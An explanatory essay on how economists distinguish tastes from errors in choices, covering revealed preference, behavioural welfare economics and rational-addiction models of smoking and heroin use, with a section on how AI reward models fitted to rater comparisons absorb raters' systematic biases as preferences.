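# Tastes or Errors: How Economists Explain Anomalous Choices, and What Follows for AI Reward Models

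## What does it mean to explain a choice by a taste or by an error?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. This is harder when people seem to choose against their own interests, and economists explain such choices in one of two ways. The choice may express a taste (or preference), which is something the person wants for its own sake. Or it may be an error, a choice that fails to serve the person's own tastes because of a false belief, inattention, a miscalculation or a lapse of self-control. The two explanations have competed in economics for decades. They now matter in artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems on human choices, which can contain the same errors.

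Suppose a woman buys a pack of cigarettes every day and says she wants to stop. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, estimates from a national health survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68% of them, like her, wanted to quit, and 53% tried during the year, but fewer than 9% succeeded.

On the taste account, she likes smoking enough to accept its drawbacks. She knows roughly what cigarettes do to her health, weighs that against the pleasure of smoking and the misery of withdrawal, and buys the pack. She sincerely wants to stop, but would do so only if stopping were easier, just as many people would learn the piano if it took less practice.

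On the error account, she weighs the same pleasure and harm on Sunday evening and decides to quit. On Monday morning the pleasure is immediate and the harm is decades away, so she buys another pack and puts off quitting until Tuesday. Economists call this extra weight on the immediate moment present bias, and it makes people depart from plans they made earlier. Her purchases are the same on both accounts.

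The two explanations lead to very different policies. If smoking is a taste, the only case for taxing it is the harm smokers do to other people. Gruber (2003), in *The New Economics of Smoking*, puts that harm low, partly because smokers who die early collect less in public pensions, and he notes that on this reasoning the right American cigarette tax might be even lower than it was in 1995. He and Botond Köszegi then changed one assumption and gave the smoker present bias. The case for a tax then also includes the harm she does to herself but ignores when she buys, which economists call an internality. They valued the lost years of life at $35 a pack. Even mild present bias justified a tax of $1 to $2 a pack on top of any charge for harm to others, and the stronger bias that laboratory experiments suggest raised this to between $5 and $10.

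The accounts also differ on whether the tax helps the smoker. A higher tax leaves her worse off if she smokes because she likes it, but if she smokes because she cannot keep to her plans, the tax helps her keep to them. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this using surveys of well-being in the United States and Canada. In both countries, people prone to smoking reported being happier when cigarette taxes went up. That favours the error account, though Gruber concedes that the comparison is not an ideal experiment.

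### Reading tastes off choices

Economists write a person's tastes as a utility function, which gives higher numbers to options the person prefers. To get from this function to behaviour, they assume that the person ranks the options, knows which are available, and picks the one that ranks highest (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*). Under these assumptions, an observer can infer the ranking from the choice, a method called revealed preference. For example, an observer who knows the prices and what a shopper bought can work out what else she could have afforded for the same money, and rank the basket she chose above those alternatives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*).

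Paul Samuelson, who introduced the method in 1938, wanted to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not go that far. One reason not to is that people can have preferences about things they cannot choose. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of preferring one season to another. If tastes exist apart from choices, then choices are evidence about tastes and can be misleading. Under Samuelson's definition, a choice could not be an error in the sense used here, because whatever a person chose would be what they preferred.

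The method needs choices to be consistent. The minimum requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a person picks X when Y is available, then no menu that offers both should lead her to pick Y and leave X. Suppose a diner can have an omelette or fish, and orders the omelette. The next day the menu lists an omelette, fish and oysters, and she orders the fish. That violates the axiom, since no single utility function can put the omelette above the fish and the fish above the omelette. (Had she ordered the oysters, there would be no problem.)

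Violating the axiom doesn't prove that a person has made an error. The diner may infer from the oysters on the menu that the kitchen had a fresh delivery that morning, which would make the fish a better choice than it was the day before. If the second dish is described as "fish from today's delivery", the conflict disappears. Obeying the axiom also doesn't show that a person chooses well. The smoker faces the same two options every morning and takes the cigarettes every time, which is consistent. The observer finds a conflict only by including choices she makes in advance, such as a bet with a friend that she will have quit by Friday. Gruber lists such bets among the usual methods people use when trying to stop.

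Whether Sunday's and Monday's decisions conflict depends on whether the day is part of the option or only part of the setting. Economists call a feature of the setting a frame when it changes the choice without changing the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model a choice as the response to a set of alternatives A and a frame f, where the frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. The wording of a question can be a frame, and so can a box that a form's designer has ticked in advance. The oysters are not a frame if they give information about the fish. So someone has to judge what is relevant before calling anything a frame, and the choices alone do not show what is relevant.

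An anomaly is a regular pattern of choice that the standard model of a consistent, well-informed chooser does not predict. Richard Thaler popularised the term in a series of journal columns. In one of them, *The Winner's Curse* (1988), he counted a finding as an anomaly if economists could fit it into the standard model only with difficulty or with implausible assumptions, and he acknowledged that both are matters of judgement. In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, Thaler and Imas (2025) give the example of two coffee shops. Someone who prefers the coffee at Joe's but will pay more for a cup at Bob's is behaving in a way that needs explaining, whereas two people who like different shops simply have different tastes.

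Errors are easiest to diagnose when nobody doubts what the chooser wants. Thaler and Imas describe a classroom auction for a jar of coins in which the average bid falls well short of the jar's value, but the winner almost always overpays. The same thing happened to oil companies bidding for drilling rights, who tended to win the sites their own geologists had been too optimistic about, which makes a taste for winning a less plausible explanation. In both cases, we can compare the bid with what the prize was worth in money. We can't check the smoker's choice this way, because what a cigarette is worth to her is what's in dispute.

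### How many stories fit the same choices

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, B. Douglas Bernheim (2008) distinguishes two ways to explain choices that break the standard axioms. One is to add to the list of things the person cares about, for example by supposing that she cares which dishes were on the menu as well as which one she eats. The other is to keep the list short and suppose that something in the decision process distorts how her tastes translate into choices. Either explanation can usually be made to fit, and often both can.

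His treatment of present bias shows that two explanations of the same choices can have opposite implications. Suppose the smoker, whenever she decides, gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. The familiar reading is that her real tastes weight all days equally and that she errs by giving later days too little weight, so she smokes too much by her own standards. But the same choices fit a person whose real tastes halve the weight with each further day, to a half for tomorrow and a quarter for the day after, and who errs by anxiously exaggerating distant events. By those tastes an illness thirty years off should hardly count, yet she gives it half weight. On this reading she smokes too little, and a tax on smoking would make that worse.

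Smokers' choices do not rule out the anxious reading, so the many people who would reject it must do so on other grounds. Bernheim lists other possible explanations, including a bargain between a patient self and an impatient one, and a person with perfectly steady tastes who dislikes having temptation within reach. This last explanation is also based on taste, and it too can explain why a smoker might pay to keep cigarettes out of the house.

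### Three claims about tastes

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that tastes predict what people do, that tastes are stable, and that satisfying them is good for the person. The standard economic analysis of welfare, or how well off a person is, needs all three. Bernheim (2016) reduces this approach to three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements, and those preferences guide our choices. Given these premises, an economist can answer a hard question, such as whether Norma is better off with a salad than with a sandwich, by answering an easier one, which is what she would choose.

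Prediction is the easiest of the three to test, but it establishes the least. By Gruber's figures, a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts smoking by 5 to 6%. A model of smokers with steady tastes predicts a fall, and so does a model of smokers with present bias, so the fall doesn't show whether they smoke too much. A utility function can even predict well because it has an error built into it. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. A utility function fitted to her choices would rank the yellow box above the red one, and it would keep predicting her choices correctly until she looked inside.

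Revealed preference also tacitly assumes that tastes are stable, because it pools choices from different days. If tastes change in between, an observer can't infer either day's ranking from an omelette chosen on Monday and fish chosen on Tuesday. Bernheim thinks the premise of coherent, stable preferences is untenable. In his view, people have no finished ranking. They have many separate feelings, such as worry about money or pleasure in a glass of wine, and they combine these only when a choice or a question forces them to, with weights that depend on the setting. If he is right, some choices that look like errors are neither errors nor expressions of a settled taste, and there is no "true" preference behind them to find.

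The claim about welfare can fail even where the other two hold. In a 2008 paper, Bernheim imagines a man who must divide a prize with a partner and always splits it evenly, because taking more would make him feel guilty. He might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize. None of his choices can reveal this, because if he is asked to decide whether someone else should divide the prize, he is responsible again and feels guilty. His behaviour is stable and predictable and satisfies the weak axiom, but it does not show which outcome is best for him.

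Bernheim does not take this as a licence to overrule people, because he separates judgements about ends from judgements about means. Norma's choice of box was a bad judgement about means, and looking inside the box would correct it. If she knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who thinks she should prefer pears only has a different idea of the good life. Bernheim argues that no economic research has shown that people like the wrong things. This seems right for fruit, but it helps less with the smoker, who knows what cigarettes are like and judges smoking differently on Sunday and on Monday. To say which judgement is the mistake, an economist needs to know her true preferences, but economists commonly infer those from the choices that are not mistakes, a circularity that Bernheim himself points out.

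### The same inference in a reward model

A reward model scores the outputs of an AI system, and developers build it from human comparisons. Rawat (2026) describes the usual procedure in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Raters compare answers because most people can say which of two paragraphs they prefer, but few can give a paragraph a meaningful mark out of a hundred. The reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. The developers collect many picks and adjust the reward model until its scores make those picks as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point into regions where the scores are unreliable.

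To turn scores into probabilities, the developers assume the logit choice rule, by which the better option wins more often the larger its advantage:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, raters should pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these percentages. Training uses the same rule to infer scores from choices. If raters pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Economists have long used the same formula for consumer choice, with products in place of answers and utility in place of the score. Rawat traces this use to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work.

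The dispute over tastes and errors matters here because the rule has no separate term for errors that consistently go the same way. It does allow for random errors, which are one way to understand why B still wins 27 times in 100. Suppose that raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the longer one 73% of the time. The fitted model will give the longer answer an extra point. Perhaps the raters like detail, or perhaps they are in a hurry, mistake length for knowledge, and would change their minds if they checked. The score is the same in either case, and a language model trained on it learns to write at length. The formula treats every systematic tendency of the raters as something they want. Rawat draws the economist's conclusion that training on preferences does not amount to welfare analysis unless the learned score has a structural interpretation, which here would mean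 an account of how raters get from what they want to what they pick.

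## How can habits and addictions be explained without any change in tastes?

George Stigler and Gary Becker, two economists at the University of Chicago, developed the most ambitious version of the taste account. They set out to explain heroin use, brand loyalty and fashion by assuming that tastes stay the same for life and hardly differ between people.

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) takes its title from a Latin proverb usually translated as "there is no disputing about tastes". People quote the proverb to end an argument when, for example, one person likes opera and another can't stand it. Stigler and Becker suggested another reading, in which nobody argues over tastes because tastes, like a mountain range, are the same for everyone and don't change.

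Stigler and Becker preferred to assume that tastes are fixed because they thought the assumption was more useful for research. Suppose a woman listens to more opera at forty than at twenty. An economist who says her tastes changed has nothing further to do and leaves the question to psychologists. An economist who rules that answer out has to keep looking for a change in her income or in the prices she faces, including prices that no shop posts. Stigler and Becker did not think anyone could prove directly that tastes are fixed, and they listed things they could not explain, such as why polygynous societies are so rare. They asked economists to judge the two views by their "comparative analytical productivities", that is, by which one gives more useful results.

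That is a sensible way to choose a research method, but an assumption can be productive without being true.

### Skill at consuming things

Stigler and Becker supposed that people want things they produce for themselves, which they called commodities, rather than the goods they buy, as in the textbook model. A household combines market goods with its own time and skills to produce commodities such as good health or an enjoyable evening. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce a little more. The utility function ranks commodities and never changes, so Stigler and Becker explain changes in behaviour by changes in shadow prices.

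Their main example is music. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that listening builds skill. They called the accumulated effect of past consumption "consumption capital", and for music it means that a practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour at the opera than a novice does. They wrote the shadow price of appreciation as

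w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the appreciation she gets from one more hour of listening, and A is the value of the future hours she saves because listening today makes her a better listener tomorrow. Practice raises MP, so the price of appreciation falls and she consumes more of it. A shrinks towards zero at the end of life, when little time is left to use new skill, so Stigler and Becker expected people to get hooked on music more strongly when young.

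Whether she also spends more hours listening depends on the elasticity of her demand for appreciation, which is the percentage by which her consumption rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose practice doubles the appreciation she gets from an hour, which halves the price of appreciation if we ignore A. With an elasticity of 1.5, she consumes about 2.8 times as much appreciation, which takes 41% more hours. With an elasticity of 0.5, she consumes 41% more appreciation in 29% fewer hours.

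Heroin works the opposite way. The commodity is euphoria, and each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses will give. This future effect is a cost, so the shadow price becomes w/MP + A. Suppose long use has halved the euphoria from a dose, so that euphoria costs twice as much as it did. A user whose elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5 will consume 29% less euphoria but use 41% more heroin to produce it, even though her tastes have not changed. If her elasticity were 1.5, she would consume less of both.

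In Stigler and Becker's model, a heroin user's consumption grows because her demand for euphoria is inelastic. Economists had commonly said the reverse, that addiction makes people respond little to price. The model also implies that a tax on a harmfully addictive good mainly takes money from addicts and does little to reduce their use.

Stigler and Becker insisted that an economist could test this by estimating the elasticity of demand for euphoria from changes in the price of heroin. The test requires the strong assumptions that doubling the inputs doubles the euphoria and that all input prices, present and future, rise by the same known percentage. "Harmful" is a technical term here, meaning only that consuming now reduces consumption capital later. In a footnote, they added that they did not mean it is unwise to consume such goods.

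### Custom, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker treated habit as a way to save on the cost of deciding, whereas John Stuart Mill thought that rulers act largely on the habits and maxims of their community, whatever their own interests. A shopper who buys the same item repeatedly can search for the best price every time, or search occasionally and return to the same shop in between, even though its price worsens relative to the best available by a fraction g with each purchase. If a search costs C and the item costs p, she does best to search about once every √(2C/(gp)) purchases. If a search costs her $8, the item costs $25 and g is 1%, she should search once every eight purchases. An observer who saw her return seven times without searching might call her a creature of habit, even though she was keeping her total spending on searches and purchases as low as she could.

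The same reasoning explains why people keep old habits when their circumstances change. Knowledge of how to live in a particular place is a kind of capital. It is not worth replacing for a temporary change, and an old person has fewer years than a young one to benefit from replacing it. So the young adapt faster to a permanent change even if they have the same tastes as their grandparents.

Advertising was a harder case, because John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its main purpose is to create wants. Stigler and Becker thought it "neither necessary nor useful" to say that it does. Suppose a necklace gives its wearer prestige, and that buyers will pay $100 for a unit of prestige from any source, whether jewellery, cars or parties. If they believe that the necklace provides one unit, the jeweller can charge $100. If advertising convinces them that it provides 1.25 units, the jeweller can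 charge $125. The buyers' taste for prestige has not changed, and they still think they are paying $100 a unit for it.

This version has implications that a simple appeal to changed tastes lacks. A jeweller, for example, may have more reason to advertise when prestige has many other sources, because the extra prestige the jeweller supplies does not then lower the price of prestige. Textbooks, by contrast, taught that firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise.

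But Stigler and Becker keep tastes fixed only by letting beliefs vary. They acknowledged that the buyer's belief may be incorrect, and that the knowledge advertising produces may be "real or fancied". If the necklace impresses nobody, the buyer has made an error, just as Bernheim's Norma did when she misremembered what was in the yellow box. Fixed tastes therefore don't rule out errors, so Galbraith could accept the whole model and still object to the advertisement.

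Fashion seems to be the clearest case of fickle taste, and Stigler and Becker called their comments on it tentative. They proposed that people follow fashion to gain social distinction, which comes partly from a person's surroundings and partly from his own efforts. Suppose a man's surroundings give him 80 units of distinction and his efforts give him 20. If a pay rise makes him want 10% more distinction, he has to produce all ten extra units himself, so his efforts rise by half. That would explain why fashion looks like a luxury. When his neighbours also get richer and dress better, his surroundings provide less distinction, and he has to spend more to keep up. The account also fits the fact that fashions appear in clothes and books, which are cheap and visible, but not in engine pistons.

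Stigler and Becker objected that changing tastes give a theorist "endless degrees of freedom". Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained, because a rise in price must reduce the quantity that people want. This is an advantage in the shopping example, where an economist could measure every term in the formula. The advantage is weaker for euphoria or distinction, which nobody can measure directly. A theorist who may invent a new commodity to explain each puzzle also has a good deal of freedom.

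Russell Dabbs recounts that Becker later found this treatment unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) divides consumption capital into personal capital, which comes from a person's own past, and social capital, which comes from other people's influence.

### Habits before Becker and Murphy

Economists had modelled habits before, mostly by relaxing consumption independence, the assumption that what people consumed yesterday doesn't affect what they want today. Few economists ever believed it literally. Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, quotes Samuelson's 1952 remark that the wine he drank yesterday and the wine he will drink tomorrow can be expected to affect how he trades off wine against milk today.

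In *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970), Pollak lets past purchases shift present demand. His consumers are myopic, in that they do not foresee that what they buy now will change what they want later. Pollak later showed that a single utility function can summarise such people's settled, long-run behaviour only under a particular condition. So an economist who observes them only after their habits have formed can't assume that a fixed set of tastes explains their behaviour.

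Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal took the opposite approach in 1973. In their model of economic growth, a planner chooses consumption for the whole future, knowing that people will judge each day's consumption against a weighted average of their past consumption, with recent days counting most. They asked when consumption on one date raises the value of consumption on another. Biswas repeats a well-known example in *A Note on Complementarity Over Time*. Someone invited to a big dinner may eat a heavier breakfast and a lighter lunch, which makes breakfast and dinner complements.

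Biswas also found a flaw in their definition. It compares two meals by reference to a third, so the result can depend on which third meal is used. Breakfast and supper may be complements when the third meal is lunch but substitutes when it is high tea. Later economists avoided this problem by asking instead whether people buy less of a good now if it will be more expensive next year.

### The smoker's stock

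In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) combined forward-looking choice with consumption capital. They claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts have stable preferences and follow a consistent plan that takes the future into account.

At each moment, the smoker's utility is u(y, c, S). Here c is her smoking, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock that sums up her past smoking. The function u never changes. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

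dS/dt = c − δS

so that smoking adds to it, and it wears off at the rate δ. If δ is 0.5 a year and she stops, 61% of the stock is left after one year and 37% after two. She chooses a plan for her whole life that makes total utility as high as possible within her budget, and she discounts future utility at a constant rate σ, her rate of time preference.

The model depends on distinguishing two effects of the stock. A larger stock lowers her utility at any given level of smoking, because it harms her health and builds tolerance, so the same cigarettes satisfy her less. It also raises her marginal utility, which is the utility one more cigarette adds. A heavy smoker is therefore worse off than a light smoker but gains more from the next cigarette.

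Because she looks ahead, the full price of a cigarette to her includes both the shop price and the money value of the harm that a slightly larger stock will do to her health and earnings for as long as it lasts. For a beneficial habit such as jogging, the future effect is a gain, and she subtracts it. These future effects complicate revealed preference even when nobody makes errors. Auer (2026) gives the example of sugar in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* If eating sugar today will make it less enjoyable tomorrow, a shopper will pay less for a gram than the pleasure it gives her now is worth to her. If it will leave her craving more, she will pay more than that pleasure is worth. In purchase records for breakfast cereal, Auer found that allowing for habits made households' choices look more coherent.

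Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now raises her consumption later, a property known as adjacent complementarity. For a smoker, whether this holds depends on two opposing effects. As her stock of past smoking grows, each cigarette adds more to her utility, so she smokes more. But each further addition to the stock also does more harm, which raises the full price of a cigarette and discourages smoking.

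To compare the two, they approximated utility by a quadratic function. Its coefficient α_cs measures how much the stock raises the marginal utility of smoking. The coefficient α_ss is negative and measures how fast the damage steepens. Adjacent complementarity holds when

(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

A high σ makes this condition easier to meet because an impatient smoker gives future damage little weight, and a high δ does so because the damage wears off quickly. But if the damage steepens fast enough as her stock grows, a smoker will smoke less even though she craves each cigarette more.

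### Two smokers with the same craving

A steady state is a level of smoking that exactly replaces what wears off, so that c = δS and nothing changes. What happens near it depends on a number that Becker and Murphy call B:

B = δ(σ + δ) + α_ss/α_cc + (σ + 2δ)α_cs/α_cc

The coefficient α_cc is negative and measures how quickly extra cigarettes lose their appeal at any one moment. If B is positive, the steady state is stable, so a smoker who moves away from it drifts back, but if B is negative, she drifts further away.

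Some invented numbers show how this works. Let α_cc = −1, α_ss = −0.57, α_cs = 0.75 and δ = 0.5, with time in years. Two smokers share all of these and differ only in their patience. (Becker and Murphy also assume, to keep the algebra manageable, that life is endless and that the interest rate equals σ.)

| | Impatient smoker, σ = 0.5 | Patient smoker, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on utility a year from now | 61% | 95% |
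| (σ + 2δ)α_cs, to compare with 0.57 | 1.125 | 0.788 |
| B | −0.055 | 0.0575 |
| Extra smoking for each extra unit of stock | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| What happens to a deviation from the steady state | grows 18% a year | shrinks 19% a year |

Both women meet the condition for adjacent complementarity, so both are potentially addicted. Suppose each starts with one unit of stock more than her steady state. That extra unit wears off at a rate of 0.5 a year. The patient smoker responds by smoking 0.28 more, which is less than what wears off, so half of the gap is gone in about three years. The impatient smoker smokes 0.66 more, which is more than what wears off, so her stock grows, she smokes still more, and the gap doubles in a little over four years. If she had started just below her steady state, her smoking would have gradually fallen towards zero.

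Becker and Murphy thought unstable steady states were essential to understanding addiction. Such states explain how people with identical tastes can end up as heavy smokers or non-smokers because of small differences early on. If the craving effect also weakens as the stock gets large, there is a second, stable steady state at a high level of smoking. People then end up near zero or near that high level, with few in between. Becker and Murphy observed that cigarette and cocaine use follow this pattern, while alcohol use is spread more evenly, presumably because many drinkers are not addicted.

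Stress or peer pressure can also start an addiction in Becker and Murphy's model, by adding to the stock or temporarily raising demand. A soldier in Vietnam might have started using heroin under extreme stress and built up enough stock to continue after the stress had gone. Most addicted veterans stopped once they were home, but many did not. The model can explain both outcomes by which side of the unstable point a veteran's stock was on when he returned.

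In the example, the steady state becomes unstable when σ, the rate of time preference, passes 0.28. This is awkward for the claim that tastes are the same for everyone, because time preference is itself a taste. Stigler and Becker had written in 1977 that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply a discount rate of zero, and that they knew of no significant behaviour on which time preference had shed light. But the 1988 theory needs a rate above zero to produce unstable steady states. As long as the quadratic function is concave, which roughly means that she prefers moderate amounts to a mixture of extremes, setting σ to zero makes B greater than (δ + α_cs/α_cc)². A square can't be negative, so B is positive and the steady state is always stable.

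Becker and Murphy suggested a way around this. Someone who doesn't discount the future at all but has only a few years to live will behave as if σ were roughly one divided by the years remaining. This can explain a very old smoker but not someone who takes up smoking at sixteen, because the smoker in the example would need to have less than four years left for σ to pass 0.28. Other economists have dropped the assumption of a fixed discount rate. In Braun and Vanini's model (*On Habits and Addictions*, 2003), heavy past consumption can itself make a person more impatient.

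### Quitting, bingeing and responding to prices

Becker and Murphy derived quitting "cold turkey", or stopping all at once, from strong complementarity, though many people quit this way and it looks like a desperate measure against weak willpower. If α_cs for the impatient smoker rises from 0.75 to 0.8, her utility is no longer concave, because α_cs² is 0.64, which exceeds the 0.57 that concavity allows. There is then no smooth path near the steady state. Instead, there is a critical level of the stock. Her best plan is to smoke heavily, now and in future, if her stock is just above that level, and to give up if it is just below.

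Smoking moderately is a poor plan because a cigarette is worth most to someone who smokes a lot before and after it. So a small event, such as a price rise, can lead a heavy smoker to quit entirely. Quitting hurts badly in the short run, but she accepts the pain for a larger gain later, and cutting down gradually would suit her less.

They also saw no special problem in a smoker who wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, and compared her to a single person who wants to marry but hasn't. While she looks for an easier way to quit, she may try a clinic, chewing gum and jogging, and fail each time because she doesn't know in advance which method will work for her.

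This reading of failed attempts is possible but hard to refute, since almost any number of failures could be a rational search for the right method.

Explaining binges requires a second stock. In Becker and Murphy's example of overeating, one stock is a habit of eating, which builds up and fades quickly and makes eating more attractive. The other is weight, which changes slowly and makes eating less attractive. When a thin person starts to eat more, her habit builds up faster than her weight. Eventually she gains enough weight that she cuts back. The habit then fades quickly, which keeps her eating little even as she gets thinner, until her weight is low enough for the cycle to begin again. She foresees the whole cycle and never regrets her plan.

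The predictions about prices are more useful, because economists can check them. Suppose the price of cigarettes rises by one unit for the patient smoker from the table, and the value she puts on an extra dollar stays fixed at 1. (The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.) If she knows that the rise will last for a year, she cuts her smoking by 1.25 units at once. If she knows it is permanent, she cuts it by 2.07 at once and by 4.78 in the end. A temporary rise has less effect because she expects to smoke more when it is over, and that makes smoking now more worthwhile. After a permanent rise, her smoking keeps falling for years as her stock runs down. Becker and Murphy inferred that a brief police crackdown will do little to reduce drug use, even where a lasting increase in price would reduce it a lot.

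By the same logic, she will cut back today if she learns that the price will go up next year. Pollak's myopic consumers would not react until the price changed, so this prediction distinguishes the two theories. Economists have since tested it on cigarettes.

These results also conflict with the 1977 paper. Stigler and Becker expected taxes on harmful addictive goods to have little effect on addicts' use. Becker and Murphy concluded that in the long run, demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than demand for other goods does. Both papers assume stable tastes and consumption capital, but they make opposite predictions because their other assumptions about how the stock of that capital works differ. Confirming one of the predictions would therefore not confirm that tastes are stable.

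Crawford worked out exactly which patterns of prices and purchases are consistent with forward-looking habits, without assuming any particular formula for utility. When he applied this test to household data, allowing for habits improved the fit considerably. But at least three different economic models could explain some of the same households, and he notes that they can't all be right.

Economists nevertheless still use the model. In *Addiction Classics*, Røgeberg (2020) describes it as a standard tool for economists who study addiction. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) cites recent uses of similar models for social media and hand-washing, and *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026) extends the model to include random relapses.

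### Would the user be worse off without the drug?

Stigler and Becker claimed that if a person uses heroin while accurately foreseeing the harm, preventing her from using it would make her worse off. When critics objected that real addicts are miserable, Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something terrible has happened to them, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. Røgeberg points out that, on this view, addiction calls for no more government attention than any other consumption choice.

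The heroin user has compared every plan open to her, including abstinence, and picked the one with the highest utility. If someone removes every plan except abstinence, her utility can't rise, and it falls unless she was indifferent between abstinence and the plan she chose. The same is true of anyone who picks the highest-ranked option from any list. The argument does not depend on consumption capital or adjacent complementarity, or on her tastes being stable from year to year, provided that she foresees the changes and takes them into account.

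It does require that she foresees the harm. Stigler and Becker stated this as a condition, and their own account of advertising shows how it can fail. It also requires that she carries out the plan she chose, and that the utility she maximises measures how well her life goes. The first two conditions are claims about what people know and do, and evidence can count against them. The third is a judgement about what makes a person better off, and the step from "she chose it" to "it is good for her" depends on it.

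Whether an economist thinks a drug ban would hurt a user can depend on whether impatience counts as a taste or an error. Suppose a year of drug use gives a woman 10 units of pleasure, followed by 2 units of harm in each of the next ten years. If she discounts the future at σ = 0.5, the harm is worth about 3 units to her today, so she gains 7 overall and a ban would hurt her. At σ = 0.05, the harm is worth about 15 and she loses 5. With no discounting, the standard that Stigler and Becker derived from stable preferences, she loses 10. She foresees the same pleasure and harm in each case. To conclude that a ban would hurt her, an economist has to treat her impatience as a taste that deserves the same respect as a liking for pears. On the error account, her impatience could be a failure to take her own future seriously.

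Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their concept of rationality is weak, because it allows people to discount the future very heavily, and they ask whether someone who largely ignores the consequences of her actions should count as rational at all. They leave that question open. This doesn't affect their predictions about prices, which depend only on her behaviour, but the claim that she is better off requires an answer.

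Her choices can't supply one. At best they show how heavily she discounts, and she would make the same purchases whether she endorses that rate or wishes she could be rid of it. Botond Kőszegi, who worked with Gruber on cigarette taxes, has argued that any conclusion about well-being depends on something beyond observed choices and the assumption of rationality, such as brain scans, happiness surveys or an economist's own sense of what is plausible. Because of the same problem, Røgeberg argued in *Preferences, Rationality and Welfare in Becker's Extended Utility Approach* (2003) that Becker's approach is hard to use for judging welfare. On his interpretation, the approach can count even decisions that a drug has distorted as rational. A concept of rationality that broad can fit nearly everything an addict does, so it gives little assurance that what she does is good for her.

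The requirement that the smoker carry out her plan matters just as much for policy. If she makes one plan on Sunday and a different one on Monday, she has no single ranking we can use to say that a ban would hurt her. Yuengert (1999) kept the rational addiction framework but divided the smoker into conflicting selves. This change alone provided a reason to limit access to addictive goods, which the original model lacks.

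## Do addicts plan ahead, and would that show they choose well?

In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker cuts back as soon as she hears of a future price rise, while Pollak's myopic consumers wait until the price changes. Economists have tested for this difference using sales records, birth certificates, and data from soap dispensers and phones. Most of the better tests suggest that people look ahead to some extent. But a person can look ahead and still fail to do what she thinks best, so these tests show less than economists first thought.

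### Next year's price and this year's smoking

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested whether smokers look ahead, using cigarette sales and prices in American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that a higher price next year went with lower sales this year, as it should if smokers look ahead, even after allowing for this year's and last year's prices. They also found that smoking responds almost twice as strongly to a price change in the long run as in the short run, which fits a habit that takes time to weaken. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Frank Chaloupka ran a similar test on individual smokers and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

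The state results make sense only if smokers know next year's price. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, looked up 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 and found that legislatures had passed only 8 of them at least a year before they took effect. The correlation could also arise even if no smoker thinks about the future. If smoking falls fastest in states where voters dislike it, and those states keep raising their taxes, low sales this year will go with high taxes next year. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, the effect reversed, so that a higher tax next year went with more smoking this year.

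Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the standard test for rational addiction to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

The standard test relates this year's consumption to last year's and next year's, and treats a link with next year's as a sign of planning. But when consumption changes slowly, each year resembles the years on both sides of it, even if nobody plans ahead. Suppose a country's milk drinking keeps 90% of any deviation from its average from one year to the next, plus a random shock. The best guess for one year, given the years before and after, then puts a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5, on each of them. Economists try to avoid this problem by using only the part of next year's consumption that prices account for. Auld and Grootendorst's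 simulations showed that false positives were still likely when consumption was very persistent, or when demand influenced prices even slightly.

Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blamed the equation and defended the theory. They dropped next year's consumption and used next year's price directly:

c(t) = ρc(t−1) + γ₁p(t−1) + γ₂p(t) + γ₃p(t+1) + constant

Here c is consumption and p is the price. A habit shows up as a ρ between 0 and 1, and foresight as a γ₃ that differs from zero. The same Canadian data showed habits for all four goods, with ρ between 0.75 and 0.88, but foresight only for cigarettes. The estimate of γ₃ was −0.14 for cigarettes (standard error 0.015) and 0.285 for milk (standard error 0.169).

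This only narrowly resolves the milk problem. The milk estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, and Dragone and Raggi would also have counted a clearly positive estimate as foresight, since people may stock up before a price rise. Their reply also does not explain how Canadian smokers could have known next year's price.

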